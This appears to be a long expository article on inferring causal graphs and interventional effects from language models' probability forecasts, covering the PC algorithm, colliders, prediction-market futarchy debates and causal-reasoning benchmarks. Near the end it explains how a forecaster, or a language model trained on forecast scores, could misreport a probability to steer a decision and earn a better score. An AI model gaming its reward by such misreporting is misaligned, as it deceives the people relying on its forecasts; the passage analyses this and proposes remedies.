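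Repeating the questions removes only random error. The same model almost always gave identical answers in the stock experiment of *Dutch Books for Language Models*. With answers that stable, even a gap of 0.01 would pass a significance test, even if a quirk of the wording caused it. A better test is to ask both questions in each of several wordings and compare the gaps. If the gap is near 0.06 in every wording, the model probably does treat the two cases differently. If it ranges from −0.05 to 0.17, the average is weak evidence of a difference.

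The analyst also has to decide how large a gap should count. A threshold of 0.10 would treat 0.70 and 0.76 as equal and leave out the arrow from D to S. How the analyst treats unclear answers can matter even more. Cohrs and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether one variable was independent of another given a third, and collected ten yes-or-no answers to each question. For a densely connected network of molecules in human cells, GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time when unclear cases counted as dependent, but only 20% when they counted as independent.

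### From independences to graphs

Two assumptions connect conditional independences to arrows. The Markov assumption is that an event's direct causes screen it off from everything except its own effects. In the chain, the harvest is the only direct cause of a price spike, so it must screen the spike off from the drought. The faithfulness assumption, as *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) defines it, is that the graph and the Markov assumption imply every conditional independence in the probabilities, so none is a coincidence.

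The best-known method that uses these assumptions is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of events, then removes the line between any two that are independent, either on their own or given some of the others. In the drought example, all three pairs are dependent, but D and S are independent given F, so the algorithm removes the line between them. The result is D — F — S, with no arrowheads.

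The arrowheads are missing because three graphs fit the numbers equally well. To reverse the chain, calculate its tables from the joint probabilities:

P(F|S) = 0.175 / 0.325 = 0.54 and P(F|not-S) = 0.075 / 0.675 = 0.11

P(D|F) = 0.72, as before, and P(D|not-F) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16

Each graph then gives the same probability that all three events happen:

- D → F → S: P(D) × P(F|D) × P(S|F) = 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.126
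- S → F → D: P(S) × P(F|S) × P(D|F) = 0.325 × 0.54 × 0.72 = 0.126
- D ← F → S: P(F) × P(D|F) × P(S|F) = 0.25 × 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.126

The other seven combinations also match, so no further question about the probabilities of these three events can tell the graphs apart. The graphs are Markov equivalent, so even with perfect answers and no hidden common causes, the PC algorithm can only identify the set of equivalent graphs.

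*Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) tries to infer causal direction from a model's token probabilities alone, by comparing how easily the model generates each sequence from the other. For a coherent forecaster, however, P(X) × P(Y|X) equals P(Y) × P(X|Y). Any difference between the two products reflects how the model handles text in different orders, and interpreting it as a sign of causation requires an extra assumption.

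Forecasting questions often include dates, which are a more reliable clue. If the drought would happen in spring, the crop failure in autumn and the price spike in winter, only D → F → S has every cause before its effect. If the dates don't settle the order, the analyst can ask what would happen if someone made an event occur, as *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) does.

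### Why two causes of one effect stand out

One arrangement of three events, the collider, does reveal its direction. In a collider, two separate causes have the same effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance, independent of the weather, that a supplier sells the region's farmers bad seed (B). The crops fail with probability 0.96 if there is both a drought and bad seed, 0.56 with only a drought, 0.55 with only bad seed, and 0.05 with neither. These figures keep P(F|D) at 0.60 and P(F|not-D) at 0.10.

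News of bad seed alone says nothing about the weather, so P(D|B) stays at 0.30. But once the crops have failed, the two causes compete to explain the failure:

P(D|F) = 0.72

P(D|F,B) = (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.96) / (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.55) = 0.43

Learning that the seed was bad makes a drought less likely because the bad seed already explains the failure. A chain or a common cause produces the opposite pattern, in which the outer events are dependent at first and become independent once the middle one is known. The collider D → F ← B is therefore the only graph of these three events that fits, provided there are no hidden common causes.

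Adding this event also settles the direction of the original chain. The arrows from D and B now point into F. If the arrow between F and S also pointed into F, D and S would be independent until someone learned about the harvest, but they are dependent in the forecasts. So the arrow must run from F to S, and the analyst has recovered D → F → S without asking any causal questions. When an event's arrows are unclear, including an unrelated cause of that event can therefore help, even if the cause is of no interest in itself.

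This works only if the model treats the two causes as independent. People often assume that one cause makes the other more likely, even when they know nothing about the effect. Dettki (2025) checks language models for the same mistake in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*. If a model raised the probability of a drought to 0.40 after learning that the seed was bad, it would appear to assume a link between the two, and we would not detect the collider.

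### How the inference can go wrong

Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel out. Suppose the government releases grain reserves in a drought, which lowers the chance of a price spike to 0.35 if the crops fail and 0.10 if they don't. Without a drought the chances remain 0.70 and 0.20. Then

P(S|D) = 0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.25

which is the same as P(S|not-D). The drought and the price spike look unrelated, but become dependent once the harvest is known. This is the pattern of a collider, so the PC algorithm would draw D → F ← S and conclude that price spikes make crops fail. Exact cancellation is unlikely by accident, but the purpose of grain reserves is to keep prices steady. Rounding makes it more likely still, because a model that answers in steps of 5% will often give the same number to two slightly different questions.

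A hidden common cause can lead the algorithm to draw an arrow that doesn't belong. A shift in ocean temperatures might bring drought to this region and ruin harvests abroad, which would raise food prices here. A model that takes this into account will put P(S|D) above 0.50 without assuming a second path from the local drought to prices. If ocean temperatures are not among the events, the algorithm may draw an arrow from D to S. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) instead uses partial ancestral graphs, which have special marks for links whose direction is uncertain or that a hidden cause might explain. These graphs are harder to read but involve weaker causal claims.

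The definitions of the events can mislead in a similar way. Suppose half of crop failures are severe when there is a drought and a fifth are severe when there isn't, and that prices spike after 90% of severe failures and 50% of mild ones. P(S|F,D) is then 0.70 and P(S|F,not-D) is 0.58. The drought still affects prices only through the harvest, but "crop failure" doesn't distinguish severe failures from mild ones, so knowing about the drought still helps predict prices. Overlapping definitions can also mislead. Price rises of at least 20% and at least 30% are strongly dependent, but neither causes the other.

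### Asking about causes outright

A simpler method is to ask the model directly whether droughts cause price spikes. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) uses this method, prompting the model to judge whether each proposed arrow is plausible, with a warning not to treat association as causation. This takes few queries, and the answers include the direction of causation, which probabilities often can't provide.

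The main weakness is that models draw too many arrows. Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on Asia, a standard example graph of eight variables related to lung disease. When asked about each pair of variables in turn, with randomness turned off, the model found every correct arrow, but 58% of the arrows it drew were wrong. Cohrs and colleagues say this is likely because questions about two variables leave out any variables between them. The correct answer to "Do droughts cause price spikes?" is yes even if droughts affect prices only through the harvest, so the analyst would draw an arrow from D to S that isn't in the chain.

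Giving the model all the variables at once avoids some of this. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) requests the whole graph in a single query. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) had one model invent several experts, asked for a graph from each, and kept the arrows that appeared in more than half of the graphs. The results got much worse as the networks grew. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) scores how well a list of pairwise causal claims fits into one consistent graph. This is a counterpart to the coherence tests for probabilities, and it doesn't require knowing the correct graph.

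### Models that repeat what they have read

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model can generate the sentence "smoking causes cancer" because that claim appears in its training text, without being able to work out what causes what. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes a similar position.

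There is good evidence that models have memorised the usual test cases. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 only the name and variables of the Asia graph, and it reproduced every arrow. It reproduced none of the arrows in four graphs that scientists published after its training data ended. They then had models build graphs by working outwards from the root causes, and scored the results with F1. This score combines the share of correct arrows found with the share of drawn arrows that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect graph. It was 0.93 on Asia and between 0.05 and 0.60 on the new graphs.

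The new graphs are also harder, which may explain part of that drop. The five experts who built the Alzheimer's disease graph, for example, disagreed considerably. The models still found many correct arrows in two of the new graphs, so they weren't only reproducing whole memorized graphs, although they may have memorized individual links from older research.

The objection applies differently when the aim is to learn what the model assumes. A claim the model copied from a textbook can still be one of its assumptions if it also shapes the model's forecasts. The danger is that the model repeats the claim when asked about causes but doesn't use it when asked for probabilities, and asking only for causal claims can't detect this.

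### Causal claims as a starting point

Several recent methods use the model's causal claims as a rough first guess and correct them with data. Srivastava and colleagues ran the PC algorithm but did not let it remove any link that the language model had proposed. The table shows F1 scores on their three smaller new graphs, using simulated data and the same independence test throughout.

| Graph | Language model alone | PC algorithm alone | Both |
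|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

On the fourth graph, which has 63 variables, every method scored below 0.10.

*CAUSALGUARD* (2026) relies more on the data. It turns the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a probability for each arrow, samples many candidate graphs from these probabilities, removes links that the data don't support, and gives more weight to the graphs that fit the data best. The model's answers therefore affect the result less as the data accumulate. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) treats the model's claims as assumptions to be weighed against independences found in the data.

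*Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) instead relies on an ensemble of language-model "experts" and assumes that their errors are roughly independent. If five experts are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time under that assumption. But experts that share a model share its training text, and if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time.

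All of these methods are designed to recover the true graph, so they have to be adapted to find out what a model assumes. If data on real harvests corrected a mistaken arrow, the graph would no longer show the assumption that the analyst was looking for. The analyst could instead use the model's forecasts as the data and its causal claims as the first guess. Any conflict between the claims and the forecasts would then be a result worth reporting.

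### Comparing the stated graph with the implied one

Suppose a model's stated view is that droughts affect food prices only through the harvest, but its forecasts put the chance of a price spike after a good harvest at 0.45 with a drought and 0.20 without one. The gap is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between answers. The stated view may be copied from textbooks, the forecasts may count poor harvests as "good" if they fall short of failure, or they may reflect a hidden common cause. Follow-up forecasts with a finer measure of the harvest could distinguish between some of these explanations.

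Agreement between the stated and inferred graphs can also mislead. When Cohrs and colleagues read the models' written reasoning about independence, they found causal arguments, including guesses about hidden common causes. A model that reasons before forecasting may first write that droughts work through harvests and then choose numbers to match. The analyst would then recover the stated graph only because the model had used it to produce the forecasts. Comparing forecasts made with and without written reasoning would help show how much the reasoning affects them.

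*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gives some evidence that models' probability judgments can follow a causal graph. Its tasks involved two causes of one effect, and a small Bayesian network with that structure predicted the models' judgments well. Written reasoning improved the fit. However, the tasks supplied the graph, so this result doesn't show that a model's forecasts about real events follow a graph of its own.

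### The nearest attempts at the whole procedure

No published study seems to have inferred a causal graph from a language model's own stated forecasts, although the question is new enough that one could easily have gone unnoticed. Two studies from 2026 come close, but they use other kinds of answers.

In *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 analyses of how President Trump's deal-making could affect Japan's economy after 2026. A model then listed the events in each analysis, and a clustering method merged similar events, leaving 30. The researchers made a table showing which analyses mentioned which events, then applied the PC algorithm and two other methods to it. In the resulting graph, American technology controls lead to more local sourcing in US defence procurement, which leads to more Japanese investment in the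 American car industry. In a similar graph about AI investment and gold prices, the PC algorithm linked chip export controls, tensions over Taiwan and central banks' gold purchases but could not determine the direction of the links.

These graphs show which events the model mentions together, which may differ from which events it predicts will happen together. The method also drops any event that appears in all 100 documents, because a column that never varies can't be correlated with anything, so it could remove an event that is essential to the model's story. Some of the 30 events are also poorly suited to a causal graph. One is an instruction, "Monitor U.S. policy changes and economic actions through 2028", and another, "Tariff impacts may weaken JPY and increase volatility", already contains a causal claim. Kameyama and colleagues call their graphs hypotheses for experts to examine, and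 they leave it to later work to check whether repeated runs produce the same graphs.

Kabus and colleagues described three invented patients to GPT-OSS-120B and, rather than ask for numbers, asked whether the third was more like the first or the second. The prompt gave one measurement for all three patients and another for the third patient only. If the extra measurement can change the model's choice, the model must treat the two measurements as related. They varied the values, estimated how strongly each measurement affected the choice, and divided the effect of the extra measurement by the effect of the shared one. They then swapped the roles of the two measurements and repeated the process. Under their assumptions, the product of the two ratios is roughly the square of the correlation between the measurements. Ratios of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, would give a correlation of √0.24, or about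 0.49.

To look for causes, Kabus and colleagues repeated this for three patient populations per disease, such as heavy smokers and city residents exposed to polluted air. The relation between a cause and its effect should stay the same across populations, while other correlations may change. Five candidate links across two diseases passed this test, including one from smoking to a reduced ability of the lungs to pass gas into the blood. The test is conservative and missed the well-known effect of smoking on the share of a breath that a person can exhale in the first second. Kabus and colleagues set the direction of the links by deciding in advance which variables could be causes, rather than inferring it from the answers.

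Their estimates were much less scattered than the correlations the model stated directly, but they were still mutually inconsistent. The lungs' ability to transfer gas into the blood has an estimated correlation of 0.67 with the share of air exhaled in the first second and 0.75 with total lung capacity. Given these two figures, the correlation between the share exhaled and lung capacity must be at least 0.01, but the estimate is −0.55. No probability distribution has all three correlations, so no causal graph could produce them. The search for causes used other estimates from the same procedure, not these three.

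Neither study had a known graph to check its results against. In a more decisive test, the experimenter would invent a region, choose its causal links, describe both to a model, and then ask for forecasts in separate sessions. If the procedure could not recover the graph described in the prompt, there would be little reason to trust the graphs it produced for real droughts and prices.

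## Telling a causal conditional from an evidential one

A model's probabilities for a drought, a crop failure and a price spike can fit three different causal graphs equally well. An analyst can distinguish these graphs by also asking what would happen if someone made the crops fail. The evidential conditional, P(Y|X), is how likely Y is once someone learns that X has happened. The causal conditional, P(Y|do(X)), is how likely Y is if an outside intervention causes X. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the first as a question about seeing X and the second as a question about acting on X.

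The question "If the crops fail, how likely is a price spike?" calls for the evidential conditional because it doesn't specify why the crops failed. But a person or a language model may read it as a question about the effects of crop failure, as with Gordon's cross-impact matrix.

### Learning that the crops failed and making them fail

On a causal graph, an intervention removes the arrows that point into an event, fixes whether the event happens, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that intervening on an event differs from learning that it happened when one hidden cause completely controls two events. For example, suppose the air pressure drops on 20% of days, and the barometer falls and a storm follows on exactly those days. Someone who sees the barometer fall can be certain of a storm, but someone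 who pushes the needle down by hand should still put the chance at 20%.

The difference is usually smaller. Take the forecaster who thinks that merchants hoard grain in a drought. This person might put the chance of a price spike at 0.80 after a crop failure with a drought and 0.44 after one without. News of a crop failure raises the chance of a drought to 0.72, but a saboteur who destroys the crops leaves it at 0.30:

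P(S|F) = 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.44 = 0.70

P(S|do(F)) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.44 = 0.55

The first number is higher because it includes the effect of the hoarding that often accompanies a failed harvest. A forecaster who believes droughts affect prices only through the harvest would give 0.70 for both numbers.

### Interventions that separate equivalent graphs

The three Markov-equivalent graphs agree about what someone should expect on learning that the crops failed. They disagree about what happens if someone makes the crops fail:

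| | Price spike | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of a crop failure, any of the three graphs | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Making the crops fail, if D → F → S | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Making the crops fail, if D ← F → S | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Making the crops fail, if S → F → D | 0.325 | 0.72 |

If drought causes crop failure, sabotage removes the arrow between them, so the probability of drought stays at 0.30. The crop failure still affects prices. If crop failure causes both other events, no arrow points into it, so causing it by sabotage changes their probabilities just as learning of it would. In the reversed chain, sabotage removes the arrow from the price spike to crop failure, so the probability of a price spike stays at 0.325.

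A few questions may be enough to tell the graphs apart, because the answers that separate them differ by at least 0.37, while a change of wording might plausibly shift an answer by 0.10. But the choice of event matters. Making a drought happen would give a price spike a probability of 0.50 in the original chain and 0.325 in both of the other graphs, so a question about that intervention couldn't distinguish those two.

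The analyst also has to describe the intervention carefully. The saboteur should have no connection with the weather or the food market, and should destroy about as much as an ordinary crop failure. Even then, a model might treat sabotage as a sign of unrest, which could raise prices by itself. The analyst can also ask about several unrelated causes, such as contaminated fertiliser or a weedkiller accident. If the answers differ widely, the model is probably responding to the details of each story.

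The model's other forecasts provide a partial check. Without any sabotage, the crops fail and prices spike in 17.5% of cases. Making the crops fail changes nothing in those cases, so P(S|do(F)) must be at least 0.175. It can be at most 0.925, because in another 7.5% of cases the crops fail without sabotage and prices don't spike. An answer outside this range contradicts the model's own joint probabilities, whatever causal graph the model assumes.

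### The debate about conditional prediction markets

People who bet on conditional forecasts have argued about this distinction for years. In a conditional prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and refund the buyer if the condition fails, so the price works as a conditional probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system called futarchy. Voters would decide which outcomes they want, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders expect to produce them.

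In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight argues that conditional prices don't necessarily measure the effects of policies. One example is a 2022 play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The price was 18%, and other markets implied a probability of 5.4% without a declaration. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes and then to escalation, which Dynomight considers the more likely explanation. But traders could have given the same prices if they thought that the no-fly zone itself would do nothing. A declaration would still show that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and such leaders might also send tanks.

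An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) by Anders_H, gives an example in which everyone knows that a decision has no effect. There are seven equally likely scenarios. North Korea attacks the United States in two of them, whoever wins the American election, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate. Hillary Clinton wins in three scenarios and Jeb Bush in the other four, and each group includes one attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given a Clinton win and 1/4 given a Bush win. Voters who relied on these conditional probabilities to avoid an attack would choose Bush, even though their choice doesn't affect the risk.

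Specifying dates in a conditional can rule out reverse causation, but not a common cause. Suppose a company's share price is lower in a market conditional on its chief executive being fired. The falling price might be the reason for the firing, so Dynomight considers a bet on the price two years from now given a firing next month, which the later price can't have caused. But a hostile new owner might both fire the executive and ruin the company, and the price would then be low even if the firing itself helped.

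Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on whether each coin will land heads, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. Before the markets close, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and B's buyers get their money back. If it always lands heads, they win. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1 in advance, although A is the better coin to flip. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid B up to about 90% when a user of the prediction site Manifold ran this market. The article also objects that the set-up is artificial,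 since real policies rarely reveal their exact consequences just before a decision.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in the coin example are biased, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set prices, new information then arrives, and someone decides after that. The organiser can avoid the bias by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision shortly before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, each market can include waiting as an option. Prices conditional on a random decision also avoid the bias, because such a decision reveals nothing about the world.

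Making important decisions at random can be harmful. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die to limit how often this happens. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved, which is less harmful than adopting bad ones at random.

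A reply from January 2026, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias persists even if the market decides and nobody has inside information about the decision. Its example is a bronze bull in Times Square that costs half a billion dollars and does slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only in good times, they treat approval as a sign of prosperity. The price conditional on approval is then high, so the market approves the bull. Deciding a few cases at random barely helps if all bets still count. If the market approves the bull 90% of the time when the economy is strong, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss lowers the approval rate only to 88%. Counting only bets on the random cases would remove the bias in principle, but the post argues that traders could then manipulate prices cheaply, because their bets would rarely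 count.

Both sides agree that a probability conditional on someone's decision may not measure that decision's effect. They disagree mainly about how often this bias would matter and whether a market can avoid it without unacceptable drawbacks.

### What carries over to a language model

A language model has no money at stake when it answers a question, so manipulation and the cost of tying up capital don't matter. But even without traders or refunds, the 90% price in the coin example is close to the right answer to an evidential question. If the organiser flips coin B, it is almost certainly because B always lands heads, so a model that knows the rules should give a high probability of heads "if coin B is flipped". The same applies to no-fly zones, because a declaration is evidence about the leaders who made it.

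Random decisions are much easier to use with a model, because an analyst can just describe one. The prompt could state that NATO's leaders, their aims and all their other policies are as they are today, but that a lottery will decide whether they declare a no-fly zone. Suppose the model puts the probability of a nuclear launch at 18% after an ordinary declaration and 5.4% without one, but at 8% if the lottery orders a declaration and 6% if it forbids one. These forecasts imply that the no-fly zone itself accounts for only 2 points of the 12.6-point difference. However, nobody can score the lottery forecasts, because no such lottery will take place.

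A model can also make it easier to adjust for hidden common causes. Anders_H notes that one could run a separate market for every combination of a decision and the possible common causes of that decision and the outcome, then average the prices, as in the calculation of P(S|do(F)) above. Most of those markets would end in refunds, and their number would grow exponentially with the number of causes. An analyst can instead ask a model for each forecast, but still has to know which causes to include.

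A model may not be able to tell the two kinds of conditional apart. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that models trained on a fixed body of text learn P(Y|X), and that predicting the results of actions requires a different kind of system. But the text also contains reports of experiments and plain statements about causes, so a model can learn from a physics book that moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm. Causes and signals are still hard to separate because the text mixes them. A sentence such as "prices rose after the government banned exports" might describe the effect of the ban, or a shortage that led to both the ban and the price rise.

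*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a forecaster needs the right probabilities as well as the right causal assumptions. In the drought example, a model that correctly assumes the chain but puts P(S|F) at 0.50 will also put P(S|do(F)) at 0.50, when the right answer is 0.70.

### Tests with the graph and numbers supplied

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, has roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). Each question supplies the causal relations and numbers needed to answer it. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 originally answered 62% of the questions correctly and the first LLaMA model 44%. Guessing would get about half right.

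Yu and Zhou tested whether such scores depend on familiar words. They replaced names like "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders like X₁ and X₂, but kept the graph, the numbers and the correct answer the same. The table shows the average accuracy of five small models on 1,500 questions.

| Question type | Real names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
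| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The accuracy of nine larger models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters, fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points on the intervention questions. Among the small models, accuracy fell most on questions about the overall effect of a treatment, from 72.0% to 61.3%. It fell by over 21 points for stories about vaccines but rose for stories about water. The models seem to have often relied on training data about vaccines or smoking instead of working through the numbers.

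Yu and Zhou take the steady scores on observation questions as evidence that placeholders don't simply make every question harder. But those scores were barely better than guessing even with real names, so they could not have fallen much. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, which is a severe restriction on questions that require several steps of arithmetic. These results therefore show little about models that reason before they answer.

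*Vernier* (2026) reports that its method raised two small Qwen models' accuracy on intervention questions from between 58% and 68% to about 95% with real names and 100% with placeholders. The test had only 57 such questions, and a third model, Phi-3-mini, did not improve.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions include everything needed for the inference, so they never test whether a model would hold back when it has only a correlation. A forecasting question about next year's food prices, by contrast, doesn't supply a causal graph or a table of probabilities.

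### Scoring predicted effects in simulated worlds

In the real world, nobody can observe both what happened after an intervention and what would have happened without it. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this problem by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, then continue it both with and without a single change.

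In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report of a game at turn 60 and asked about events from turn 90 to turn 270. For interventional questions, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They measured whether forecasts made with knowledge of the change were closer to the outcome than the model's original forecasts. All nine models in the main comparison improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

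In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, adding an irrelevant condition hardly changed the Brier score (0.165 with it, 0.169 without). The change to a republic raised the score to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The model was clearly responding to the content of the intervention and not just to the word "if".

The other nine models' gains don't show that they predicted the intervention's effects correctly. If a model underestimates every treasury, being told about an extra 500 gold might lead it to raise its forecast, which would improve the forecast even if the model was wrong about the gold's effect. The benchmark also can't yet compare the two conditionals directly. In an ordinary game, becoming a republic is evidence that a civilisation has acquired the necessary technology, but a researcher can edit the saved game to change the government without that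 technology. Lee and colleagues plan to measure P(Y|X) across many ordinary games, but the current release doesn't include those questions.

In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured models' predicted effects directly, using 475 worlds and eleven kinds of intervention. They ran four versions from each saved game: two unedited, the second to check the replay, one with a real change and one with a placebo. For example, the real change might destroy large cities and the placebo small ones. Each model predicted quantities such as treasury, population and military strength with and without the change. They then compared the difference between the model's two forecasts with the difference between the games.

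The main measure, Capture, is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting no effect. If a change really adds 10 units and the model predicts 25, Capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. Specificity is 0 if a model changes its forecasts as much for placebos as for real interventions. Forecasting skill is measured against a baseline that continues past trends, which scores 0. The table shows some results from the main setting.

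| Model | Forecasting skill | Right direction of effect | Capture | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

None of the eleven models tested without the manual and tools had a positive Capture score here, so all would have done better by predicting no effect. Most still got the direction right more often than chance. Their main error was predicting effects that were too large. Even among predictions in the right direction, 17% to 35% were more than twice the size of the true effect. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at ordinary forecasting but only slightly better than chance at the direction of effects, so a good forecaster isn't necessarily good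 at predicting the effects of interventions.

Confusing causes with signals can explain only some of these failures. Li and colleagues altered the game's code so that civilisations' personalities would affect their behaviour, and the models started with no information about the new rules. They improved greatly when given a manual and tools, which suggests that missing information was a major problem. A model may have much more information about how crop failures affect food prices.

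A model's reaction to placebo interventions probably matters for questions about the real world, because mentioning a change in a prompt may suggest that the change is important. An analyst who asks what would happen if someone destroyed the harvest should therefore also ask about a trivial intervention, such as destroying a single field. If destroying one field raises the model's forecast of a price spike by 0.10, a similar rise after destroying the whole harvest is little evidence that the model assumes a causal effect.

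### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can be an intervention. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study "performative" forecasts, which influence their own outcomes. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing always prevents those cases. Then no forecast can be right, because a forecast above one half triggers the distancing that prevents the cases, while a lower one leads to many cases.

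Conditional forecasts solve this problem. A forecaster can predict few cases with distancing and many without it, and both forecasts are right whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal graph alone guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists exactly when the condition screens off the forecast from the outcome. Here the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision on distancing, so the decision screens it off.

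Rewarding the forecaster for giving the correct answer is harder. Suppose a government must choose between two drought-relief plans and picks the one with the higher forecast of success. Plan A works half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster gives 50% and 25%, the government picks A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A only 20%, the government picks B and the expected score is

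0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19

That is a better score, so the forecaster gains by lying about A. The lie is never tested because, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, only one decision is made, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that when forecasts can influence the condition in arbitrary ways, ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts even for the chosen option.

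One remedy, which Boeken and colleagues credit to earlier work, is to choose partly at random and divide the score by the probability of the chosen option. If the government picks A with probability q, the expected score becomes

q × (score for A / q) + (1 − q) × (score for B / (1 − q)) = score for A + score for B

The probability q cancels out, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the choice. Dynomight suggests a similar scheme for markets, in which an unpopular option goes ahead one time in ten and the bets on it are ten times as large. But every option must have some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) notes that this is a serious obstacle for decisions such as loans and construction projects.

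Boeken and colleagues' own remedy is to subtract the part of the score that comes from the outcome's unpredictability. Even an honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 for A and 0.19 for B. After the subtraction, the expected score is zero for both, so the forecaster has no reason to steer the government towards B. But estimating the subtracted part requires at least two outcomes for each chosen option, so the method can't score a forecast about a single war or election.

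A language model could learn the same bad habit if developers rewarded it for accurate conditional forecasts while its forecasts influenced real decisions. Training on past events avoids this, because the forecasts can't affect decisions already made. But developers can then score the model only on cases where the condition occurred, usually because someone chose it for a reason. Questions about past no-fly zones would teach the model what followed when leaders decided to declare one, which is the evidential conditional. To teach it the causal conditional, developers could use the results of randomised trials, which assign treatment at random.

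## Estimating the strength of causal links when the graph is given

Estimating link strengths is easier when the causal graph is given than when it must also be inferred. The analyst asks a language model for a series of conditional forecasts, then searches for the strengths that bring the graph's predictions as close as possible to those forecasts. The results can reveal unstated assumptions, such as how often an effect occurs without any of its listed causes.

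### How two causes combine

Suppose that high urbanisation (C₁) and low interest in religion (C₂) can each bring about high social mobility (E). Psychologists often combine such causes with a formula called the noisy-OR:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strength m₁ is the probability that urbanisation, when present, produces high mobility by itself, and m₂ is the same for low interest in religion. The leak, b, is the probability that something else produces high mobility, so it measures the weight a forecaster gives to unmentioned causes. The formula multiplies the probabilities that the two causes and the leak each fail to produce high mobility, which assumes that they fail independently.

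With b = 0.1, m₁ = 0.8 and m₂ = 0.6, the probability of high mobility is 0.10 with neither cause, 0.82 with urbanisation alone, 0.64 with low interest in religion alone, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.928 with both. If the causes are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives the probability of urbanisation in a society with high mobility:

P(C₁|E, not-C₂) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) = 0.89

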